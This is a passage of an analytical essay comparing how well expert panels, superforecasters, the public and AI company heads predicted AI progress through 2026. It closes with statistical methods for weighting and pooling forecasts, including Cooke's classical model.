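These forecasts covered a single year and came from people who chose to take part because they follow AI closely. That may be why they did so well. A person who reads about every new model knows the recent trend, and progress over twelve months mostly follows that trend.

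### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the forecasts of a more distinguished group of 339 experts. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought AI would reach 90% by then. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, so progress that the median expert had expected to take about five years took little more than one.

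The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, look even worse. LEAP asked about it between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. According to Todd's figures, the best score had reached 53% by the end of that year.

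A reader of the institute's post pointed out a weakness in this example. The hard section had only 15 problems, so the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score of 33% (five problems) is more than 20 percentage points either way. The four best models before it had solved one problem each, three different problems in all. But the forecasters could have allowed for luck, because LEAP asked about the best score by any model, and when many models take a short test, one will probably score well by chance.

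In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel's forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months. With the doubling time of 5.5 months that Kokotajlo had used until that April, it would reach 4.3 hours by the end of the year, and with his new figure of 4 months it would reach 6.4. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

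Todd's early LEAP forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress, and he gives two reasons that probably apply to many other panelists. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it rather than add to it, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in six months and expects 6% next will soon be forecasting far too low, because two more doublings take it to 16%.

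Murphy and colleagues found that the computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers on the panel differed only slightly in their answers. Knowing the technology made little difference to forecasts on these questions, which counts against the view that people who build AI know best. But few of the computer scientists work inside a frontier lab, so the result is little evidence about people who have used unreleased models.

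Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts, and where they disagreed, they expected slightly less progress. By 2026 that difference was fading. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### *AI 2027* and the heads of AI companies

*AI 2027* instead overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026 two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on things they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about a year and a half. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90%.

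Some predictions in *AI 2027* were too fast and others too slow, which the average doesn't show. The scenario had AI going from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, and the gap in revenue then grew. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

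Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, and some of the grades depend on how they are calculated. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so the lower figure seems fairer. For the overall grade, they preferred a stricter method that gave 65%, when averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

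The *AI 2027* forecasters had median dates later than the scenario's, so they should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%. Predicting progress a third or a half too fast is a much smaller error than the LEAP experts made on FrontierMath, where they expected progress to take at least four times as long as it did. However, FrontierMath was one of the panel's worst misses, while the *AI 2027* figure is an average over many predictions.

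Heads of AI companies seldom make forecasts precise enough to score, but Todd thinks they were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only a little. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. An error of a factor of three, at the top of that range, is more than a little. But their forecasts were still a useful guide in a year when other people's were wrong by larger factors in the other direction.

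### Mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest comparison because almost every group made a forecast about it and the result isn't a matter of taste. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, and the company released the proof in a form that a computer can check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result also caused controversy among mathematicians, but forecasts that AI was decades away from such a result were still wrong.

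Here is what people had expected:

| Forecaster | Asked in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2016 | Theorems worthy of a top journal: even odds by 2066 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2022 | The same: even odds by 2037 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | A famous open problem: even odds by about 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | A Millennium Prize Problem within a year to a year and a half |
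| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | A Millennium Prize Problem: 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | The same: 7% by the end of 2027 |

The researchers who answered ESPAI in December 2024 were the least accurate. They expected a wait of about thirty years, but AI solved Navier–Stokes after 21 months. That result alone wouldn't prove their median unreasonable, since a forecaster who gives even odds by 2054 must allow some chance of 2026. But by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems too, so the researchers had misjudged AI's progress in mathematics as a whole.

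The experts were less wrong about contest mathematics than about research. In 2016 they expected that AI would not match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for university students, until 2051. By 2022 they had moved this to 2027, which looks sensible given AI's olympiad gold in 2025. They saw that AI would soon be able to solve contest problems, but they thought research was a different kind of task. Todd made the same mistake, expecting a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new than there turned out to be.

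The score of a LEAP forecast can be a poor measure of how well experts predicted AI progress. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. AI solved one, Navier–Stokes, more than a year before that deadline, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes, won't award one for it before autumn 2028. The question will therefore probably resolve "no", and the 10% forecast would then earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Several panelists gave low figures because they expected such a delay.

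The 2030 forecast is a fairer test, although the only prize so far came more than seven years after the solution appeared. If the institute accepts the proof in time, the median expert's 20% will score 0.64, where lower is better. The experts disagreed a lot. A quarter of them gave at least 50%, which would score 0.25 or lower, and another quarter gave 10% or less, which would score at least 0.81.

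Their written reasons differed. People with high forecasts cited Hassabis, the olympiad medals and the rising scores on FrontierMath. Some added that AI can learn well from mathematics because proofs are easy to check, and that Navier–Stokes in particular might suit a computer. People with low forecasts cited how slowly such problems had been solved in the past, or said that the remaining problems needed deep new concepts or that AI would first need an entirely new design. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Few people can have known the problems better, but he was proved wrong within 15 months, as Wilbur Wright had been about flight.

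The mathematics question is good evidence for listening to AI builders about the next year or two, since Hassabis's nearly accurate remark was already public when the panel answered. It gives no reason to prefer experts to superforecasters or the reverse, because according to LEAP, experts of every kind, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers.

The forecasters on Metaculus did no better, with one partial exception. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks about a Millennium Prize Problem and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement. Over the same period, the forecast chance of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. Only 17 people had answered, so the change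 may reflect the views of just two or three of them. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), on the same site, drew 230 forecasters, who put the chance at 38% in November 2025. That was a better forecast than most, but the question was whether AI would solve a problem before people did, so someone could answer 38% while expecting no solution until 2050.

### How far to trust Todd's ranking

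Todd's October 2026 comparison covers about 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company heads slightly overestimated it. This ranking would be a strong argument for trusting company heads if it measured forecasting skill.

The groups didn't all face the same test, though. Experts, superforecasters and the public answered questions that LEAP had written in advance. Company heads chose what to predict and when, and some of their predictions are better remembered than others. Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, which Todd praises, is famous because it came true. A fair comparison would collect every prediction that a fixed list of company heads made in 2025, including vague and embarrassing ones, before looking at the results.

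Ranking experts above superforecasters is also uncertain. The 2022 tournament supports it well, because experts gave the AI results two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. LEAP supports it less well, because the two groups gave similar answers on the Millennium Prize Problems and the time horizon. The public's last place is more certain, because the public was furthest behind on FrontierMath and the time horizon. But in LEAP the public gave the highest probability that AI would match or surpass the best human minds by the end of 2030, at 26%, compared with 23% for experts and 14% for superforecasters.

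A more serious problem is that a period of fast progress rewards anyone who always expects fast progress. Imagine one forecaster who gives 80% to every claim that AI will pass some test by some date, and another who always gives 20%. Neither looks at the test. If AI passes eight tests out of ten, their Brier scores are

Always 80%: (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.16

Always 20%: (0.8 × 0.64) + (0.2 × 0.04) = 0.52

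In a slow period, when AI passes only two out of ten, the scores swap. The optimist's good score in the fast period doesn't show that the optimist can tell fast periods from slow ones. Company heads were optimistic before 2025 and will probably still be optimistic if progress stalls, so much of their success over these 18 months may come from progress happening to be fast.

Questions about benchmarks also tend to favour optimists, because researchers write benchmarks that current models fail and that companies will want to beat. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Questions about how much models help people in practice can favour sceptics. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 experts in biosecurity and virology to predict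 the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology. The models were less useful than most of the forecasters had expected.

Optimism doesn't fully explain who came closest. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting the same year of fast progress as the LEAP panel. They guessed too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench, and their ranges contained the right answer about as often as they should have. Guessing high every time would not have produced that result. They are the best example so far of people who were both optimistic and well calibrated about AI, at least for forecasts one year ahead.

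Forecasts from the summer of 2022, from the XPT later that year and from LEAP in 2025 all turned out too low. The same surge in language models caused all three errors, so they aren't independent tests. But the later forecasters had a chance to learn from the earlier ones. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's benchmark scores. Two months later its own panel began forecasting LiveCodeBench Pro, and within a few weeks AI reached the score that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

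## Whether short-term accuracy carries over to distant dates and real-world effects

Most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored since 2016 were about test results at most a few years away. But people mainly argue about when AGI will arrive and how it will affect jobs, growth and safety. A good record of predicting benchmark scores should count in those arguments only if the same skill also works over decades and outside tests. It may not, because someone can predict next year's scores well by knowing which benchmarks companies are trying to beat, and that knowledge doesn't help predict what AI will do in 2050.

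Political forecasting provides one of the few direct tests. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists on nuclear weapons still beat generalists at 25 years, while specialists on borders had no measurable advantage. Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, worsened by about 0.04 on nuclear weapons and 0.10 on borders between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts. Forecasts therefore held up better on the topic where knowledge had helped in the short run, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge long-range forecasters by their short-range results.

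With only two topics, this could easily be a coincidence. Borders also changed about twice as often as countries' nuclear status did, which made them harder for everyone to forecast. And the result depended on which events happened to occur. The specialists' advantage disappeared when Tetlock's group rescored the forecasts as if there had been a nuclear war before 2022, and it grew when they assumed instead that Iran had built a bomb.

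Researchers now face the same problem with AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy falls on other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

Participants in the 2022 XPT answered short-run questions and also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Once 38 of the short-run questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk, to see whether people who forecast the near future well had different views about the distant future. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

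This rules out a strong link but not a weak one. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the accuracy scores also hides some of any real link. Suppose that half of the variation in those scores was luck. The correlation that the institute could expect to see would then be

True correlation of 0.5: 0.5 × √0.5 ≈ 0.35

True correlation of 0.2: 0.2 × √0.5 ≈ 0.14

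The institute would almost certainly have noticed the stronger link, but would have missed the weaker one more often than not.

The result is also less useful for AI because only four of the 38 questions measured what AI could do. Someone who was good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have had no special insight into AI. All 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so forecasters' accuracy over three years at most is being compared with their beliefs about the next 78. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

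Experts and superforecasters also often gave similar answers to the short-run questions while disagreeing about the risks those questions were meant to predict, so the outcomes of those questions provide little evidence about who is right. Suppose a worried forecaster gives some event a 30% chance by 2030 and an unworried one gives it 28%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is only 30 ÷ 28, or about 1.07, which would raise the probability that the worried forecaster is right from 50% to about 52%.

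A few questions that resolve in 2030 should be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09 to one. So a "no" will be very weak evidence about which group to trust on AGI, although it will probably feel like a victory for the superforecasters.

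### Different timelines, similar scores

AI Digest's survey about 2025 allows a similar comparison using only AI questions. Respondents who expected HLMI later did very slightly better on the benchmark questions. Epoch AI gives their average score as +0.059, against −0.014 for those who expected HLMI by 2030, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap between the averages at least this big about 39% of the time.

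People who gave early dates for HLMI tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who gave late dates, but the actual scores weren't consistently high or low enough to make either group more accurate overall.

Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. If both predicted next year's benchmark scores perfectly, they could still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and neither would have reason to change his mind.

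METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for results that would change people's minds. They asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match newer models. Participants also estimated the chance of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19.

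| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of the four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

A strong enough test result would therefore settle most of the disagreement about speed, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts, but no benchmark is likely to settle the disagreement about effects. Even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up, the two groups stayed far apart on the extreme events. The experts generally thought such a speed-up implied AGI, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. The experts weren't a representative sample of the field, and with only 18 participants in total, the exact numbers mean little.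 Still, a gap between 0.5% and 18% is too wide to attribute entirely to the small sample.

### How LEAP's forecasters changed their minds

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked its forecasters how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026 and compared the answers of people who took part both times.

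| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between them. The level they most often rated most likely rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

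The spring 2026 round also asked about AGI, and here superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date than experts, 2047 against 2050, both on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The three-year difference is small next to the experts' own uncertainty. (The institute compared two rounds only on the impact question, so these figures don't show how far either group had moved its AGI date.)

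Superforecasters' agreement with experts doesn't confirm that 2050 is about right, even though superforecasters were clearly the more sceptical group in 2022. Both groups had watched the same nine months of surprising progress, so they were partly reacting to the same evidence. Some superforecasters may also have moved because experts had done better on the AI questions in the XPT. In that case, treating their new forecasts as independent support would count the experts' opinion twice. The groups have also been wrong together before. They gave similar forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems in 2025, and AI solved one far sooner than most of them expected.

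### Questions that a panel settles by its own opinion

No neutral judge can declare that AGI has arrived, so LEAP asks when most of its own panel will agree that it has. This lets the institute score the forecasts, but the answers may be later than the dates when panelists expect AGI itself. Someone who expects AGI in 2042, and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2047. A reader who takes 2047 as the date AGI arrives will think there is more time than the forecaster does.

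A question from LEAP's first round caused more serious confusion. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description fitted best. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid one. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected. The two can differ, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The other groups' answers to this question are also predicted shares of the panel, not probabilities of rapid progress.

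To see how far apart the two things can be, take two panelists. Maya thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Tom thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely, but he considers his colleagues easily impressed and expects 27% of them to choose "rapid" regardless. Their best predictions of the panel's vote are

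Maya: (0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.15) = 30%

Tom: (0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 30%

Maya and Tom give the same answer, although Maya thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Tom does. Many panelists probably skipped this calculation and just gave their own probability, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing. Since nobody knows how many did the calculation, there is no reliable way to turn the 23% back into a probability.

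### Programmers who thought AI was speeding them up

Forecasting AI's effects also requires judging how much a capable system will help people with real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that tested this. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers chose the tasks, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

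After describing the trial in detail, Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict its result. They offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy and the rest up to $100. The table shows everyone's answers as the time needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
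| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it slowed the work down. The confidence interval for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the forecasts were all far outside that range. Despite knowing how AI works, the machine-learning experts were no more accurate than the economists. The programmers' forecasts were closer, but even afterwards they believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

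The programmers were reasonably good at forecasting how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and they got feedback on this every day. But no programmer ever did the same task both with and without AI, so they had little chance to learn how much difference AI made.

The outside view would also have misled people here. Two earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, and the experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% are almost exactly halfway between those figures. But those experiments used artificial tasks. The METR programmers worked on code they knew very well, in projects averaging over a million lines, and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other programmers or to later models.

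It may well have stopped applying within months. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

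A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six take 95 minutes each and the other four take 40.

All ten tasks with AI: (6 × 95) + (4 × 40) = 730 minutes, a saving of 27%

Only the first six: 6 × 95 = 570 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 5%

If the programmer leaves the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of 5% instead of the real 27%. So the experts who predicted savings of almost 40% were badly wrong about early 2025, but they may have been only about a year too early.

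Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small research project. But the respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The trial had different participants, so both results could be right. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

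### Revenue and the wider economy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks AI is becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. METR's first trial fits this view well, but revenue doesn't, because almost everyone's revenue forecasts were too low.

AI Digest's respondents, who forecast benchmark results well, expected only about half the annualized revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had at the end of 2025. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue the next year. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion between them by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by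 the end of the year may turn out too high.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers are spending their own money. But revenue depends on what customers believe, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed a tool was saving them time when it was slowing them down. A company could pay for such a tool for a while before noticing. Mistakes like this are unlikely to explain most of a fivefold rise in revenue in a year, but they could explain some.

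Forecasts of broader effects have been less consistently wrong. Most forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Raising every forecast because AI had beaten expectations on benchmarks would have made the revenue forecasts more accurate but the public opinion forecasts less accurate.

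Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmark scores come out with every new model, whereas a trial like METR's takes months and can be out of date by the time it ends. Such trials are also getting harder to run, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

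## How to set the weights

Someone who needs a single forecast has to combine predictions from experts, superforecasters and others. Every method of combining them gives some people more influence than others, even those that seem to involve no choice.

### Averages, medians and odds

The simplest method is to average everyone's probabilities. If *n* people give probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the pooled forecast is

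*p* = (*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ*) ÷ *n*

To trust some people more than others, multiply each probability by a weight, and make the weights add up to 1:

*p* = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *wₙpₙ*

The median is the middle forecast, so one extreme answer can hardly change it. Adamczewski likes it for timelines because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Averages lack this property, and averaging years can give very misleading results. In the 2023 ESPAI, the average forecast for when there would be even odds of automating all occupations was 784,000 years away, because a few people gave enormous numbers, while the median was 70 years away.

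Averaging dates is a mistake even when all the answers are sensible. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2034, and another is sure it will arrive between 2060 and 2064. Averaging their dates gives 2045 to 2049, which both of them rule out. Averaging their probabilities gives each forecaster's period a 50% chance, which is a fairer summary. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that forecasts made by averaging experts' ranges failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of 33 real studies.

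A fourth method is to average the logarithms of the odds:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *w₁* log(*p₁* ÷ (1 − *p₁*)) + … + *wₙ* log(*pₙ* ÷ (1 − *pₙ*))

With two people and equal weights, averaging log-odds means taking the square root of the product of their odds, which gives extreme answers a lot of influence. Adamczewski found that, for ESPAI, the ordinary average gives roughly the same result as averaging log-odds after raising answers below about 10% to 10% and lowering answers above about 90% to 90%. Taking the ordinary average of these answers therefore, in effect, treats any confidence above about 90% as unjustified.

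### Weighting people by their record

Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known way to set weights from measured performance. Researchers have used his "classical model" for questions such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. It works like this:

1. Ask each expert about ten questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will. For each, the expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the true answer is lower.
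2. Count how many true answers fall below the low figure, between the low and middle figures, between the middle and high figures, and above the high figure. In the long run, a well-calibrated expert should have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of answers in these four bands.
3. Work out a calibration score, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those percentages by at least this much.
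4. Work out an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
5. Multiply the two scores, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser picks the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the same questions.
6. Average the remaining experts' probabilities, weighting each person by their combined score.

The calibration score uses the share of answers that landed in each band (*s*), the share that should have (*p*), and the number of questions (*N*). The sum of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) over the four bands is multiplied by 2*N*, and a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom turns the result into a probability. The information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *r*) over the bands, averaged over the questions, where *r* is the fraction of the plausible range that each band covers.

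Two invented experts, Nina and Omar, each answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Nina usually gives figures like 20, 50 and 80. Omar is more confident and gives figures like 30, 50 and 70.

| | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.001 |

Nina gets more than 99% of the weight. Omar's narrow ranges give him a better information score, but six of the ten answers fell outside them. If two of those six, one below its range and one above, had fallen inside, his calibration score would have been 0.10, more than fifty times higher. With only ten questions, a little luck can change the weights greatly. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a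 difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

In early tests, Cooke's method scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. They also measured success with Cooke's own formula.

Colson and Cooke ran a harder test on 33 newer studies. They set the weights with 80% of each study's questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Their combined score averaged about 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were slightly worse calibrated than the equal-weight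 ones, but they scored higher because they were about twice as informative.

This test still uses Cooke's formula, and Cooke helped to run it. But an earlier analysis by other researchers used a simpler measure and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of tests. Some even earlier tests found no significant advantage, but they removed one question at a time, which Cooke considers unfair to his method. Suppose one expert always gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another always gives 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the pooled forecast is 50%. If a tester removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads looks four times as credible as the other, and the pooled chance of the missing tail falls to 32%. If the tester removes a head instead, the pooled chance of that head also falls to 32%,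 so the method looks bad whichever toss is removed.

Performance weights helped most when the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert. If everyone is badly calibrated, there is no such expert to give more weight to.

Cooke's calibration score also assumes that the questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering questions with a common cause. In the worst case, 100 questions contained only as much information as 13 independent ones, and 68% of the experts failed when only 5% should have. Calleo adds that one set of outcomes can't fully distinguish a biased expert from one whose errors came from a single shared surprise, and the record on AI has the same problem.

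### An example from the 2022 tournament

Suppose we begin by trusting domain experts and superforecasters equally, and then look at the four AI results in the XPT. For each result, the likelihood ratio is the probability that experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability that superforecasters gave:

MATH: 21.4 ÷ 9.3 ≈ 2.30

MMLU: 25 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 3.47

QuALITY: 43.5 ÷ 20.1 ≈ 2.16

Olympiad gold: 8.6 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 3.74

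These multiply to about 65, so weights that started equal become 65 to 1, or about 98% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters.

Multiplying is right only if the four results were independent, but they were closer to a single surprise about language models. If we count them as a single event and use the typical ratio, the geometric mean, we get

⁴√65 ≈ 2.8

Experts' weight = 2.8 ÷ (2.8 + 1) ≈ 74%

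The superforecasters keep a weight of 26%. Counting the four as two independent events would raise the ratio to about 8 and the experts' weight to 89%. The number of independent events is a judgement, and it affects the weights more than any individual probability does.

The weights affect, for example, the forecast for the XPT question about Nick Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030, to which experts gave a 9% probability and superforecasters gave 1%.

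| Weights (experts, superforecasters) | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 74%, 26% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| 98%, 2% | 8.9% | 8.7% |

Switching from one kind of average to the other changes the equal-weight forecast by about as much as moving from equal weights to 74% and 26%. No set of weights can produce a forecast above 9%. Both groups gave low probabilities to all four AI results, so a reader may suspect that 9% is also too low. Changing the weights can't correct an error that everyone shares. That requires moving everyone's forecasts in the same direction, and a single surprise is weak evidence of how far to move them.

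The other 34 questions with known answers seem to support equal weights. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38. Weighting the groups by overall accuracy would return each to about 50% and the pooled forecast to 5%.

However, the institute scored experts on questions in their own fields, so the people who misjudged the price of hydrogen were mostly not the people who forecast AI. Their mistakes are weak evidence about what AI specialists know, but better evidence that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject. If half of the experts' advantage (on a log scale) came from that optimism, the ratio of 2.8 would fall to its square root, about 1.7, and their weight to 63%. For questions about what AI will be able to do in the next few years, a weight of 60% to 75% for experts is easier to defend than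 50% or 98%.

### Dividing the question

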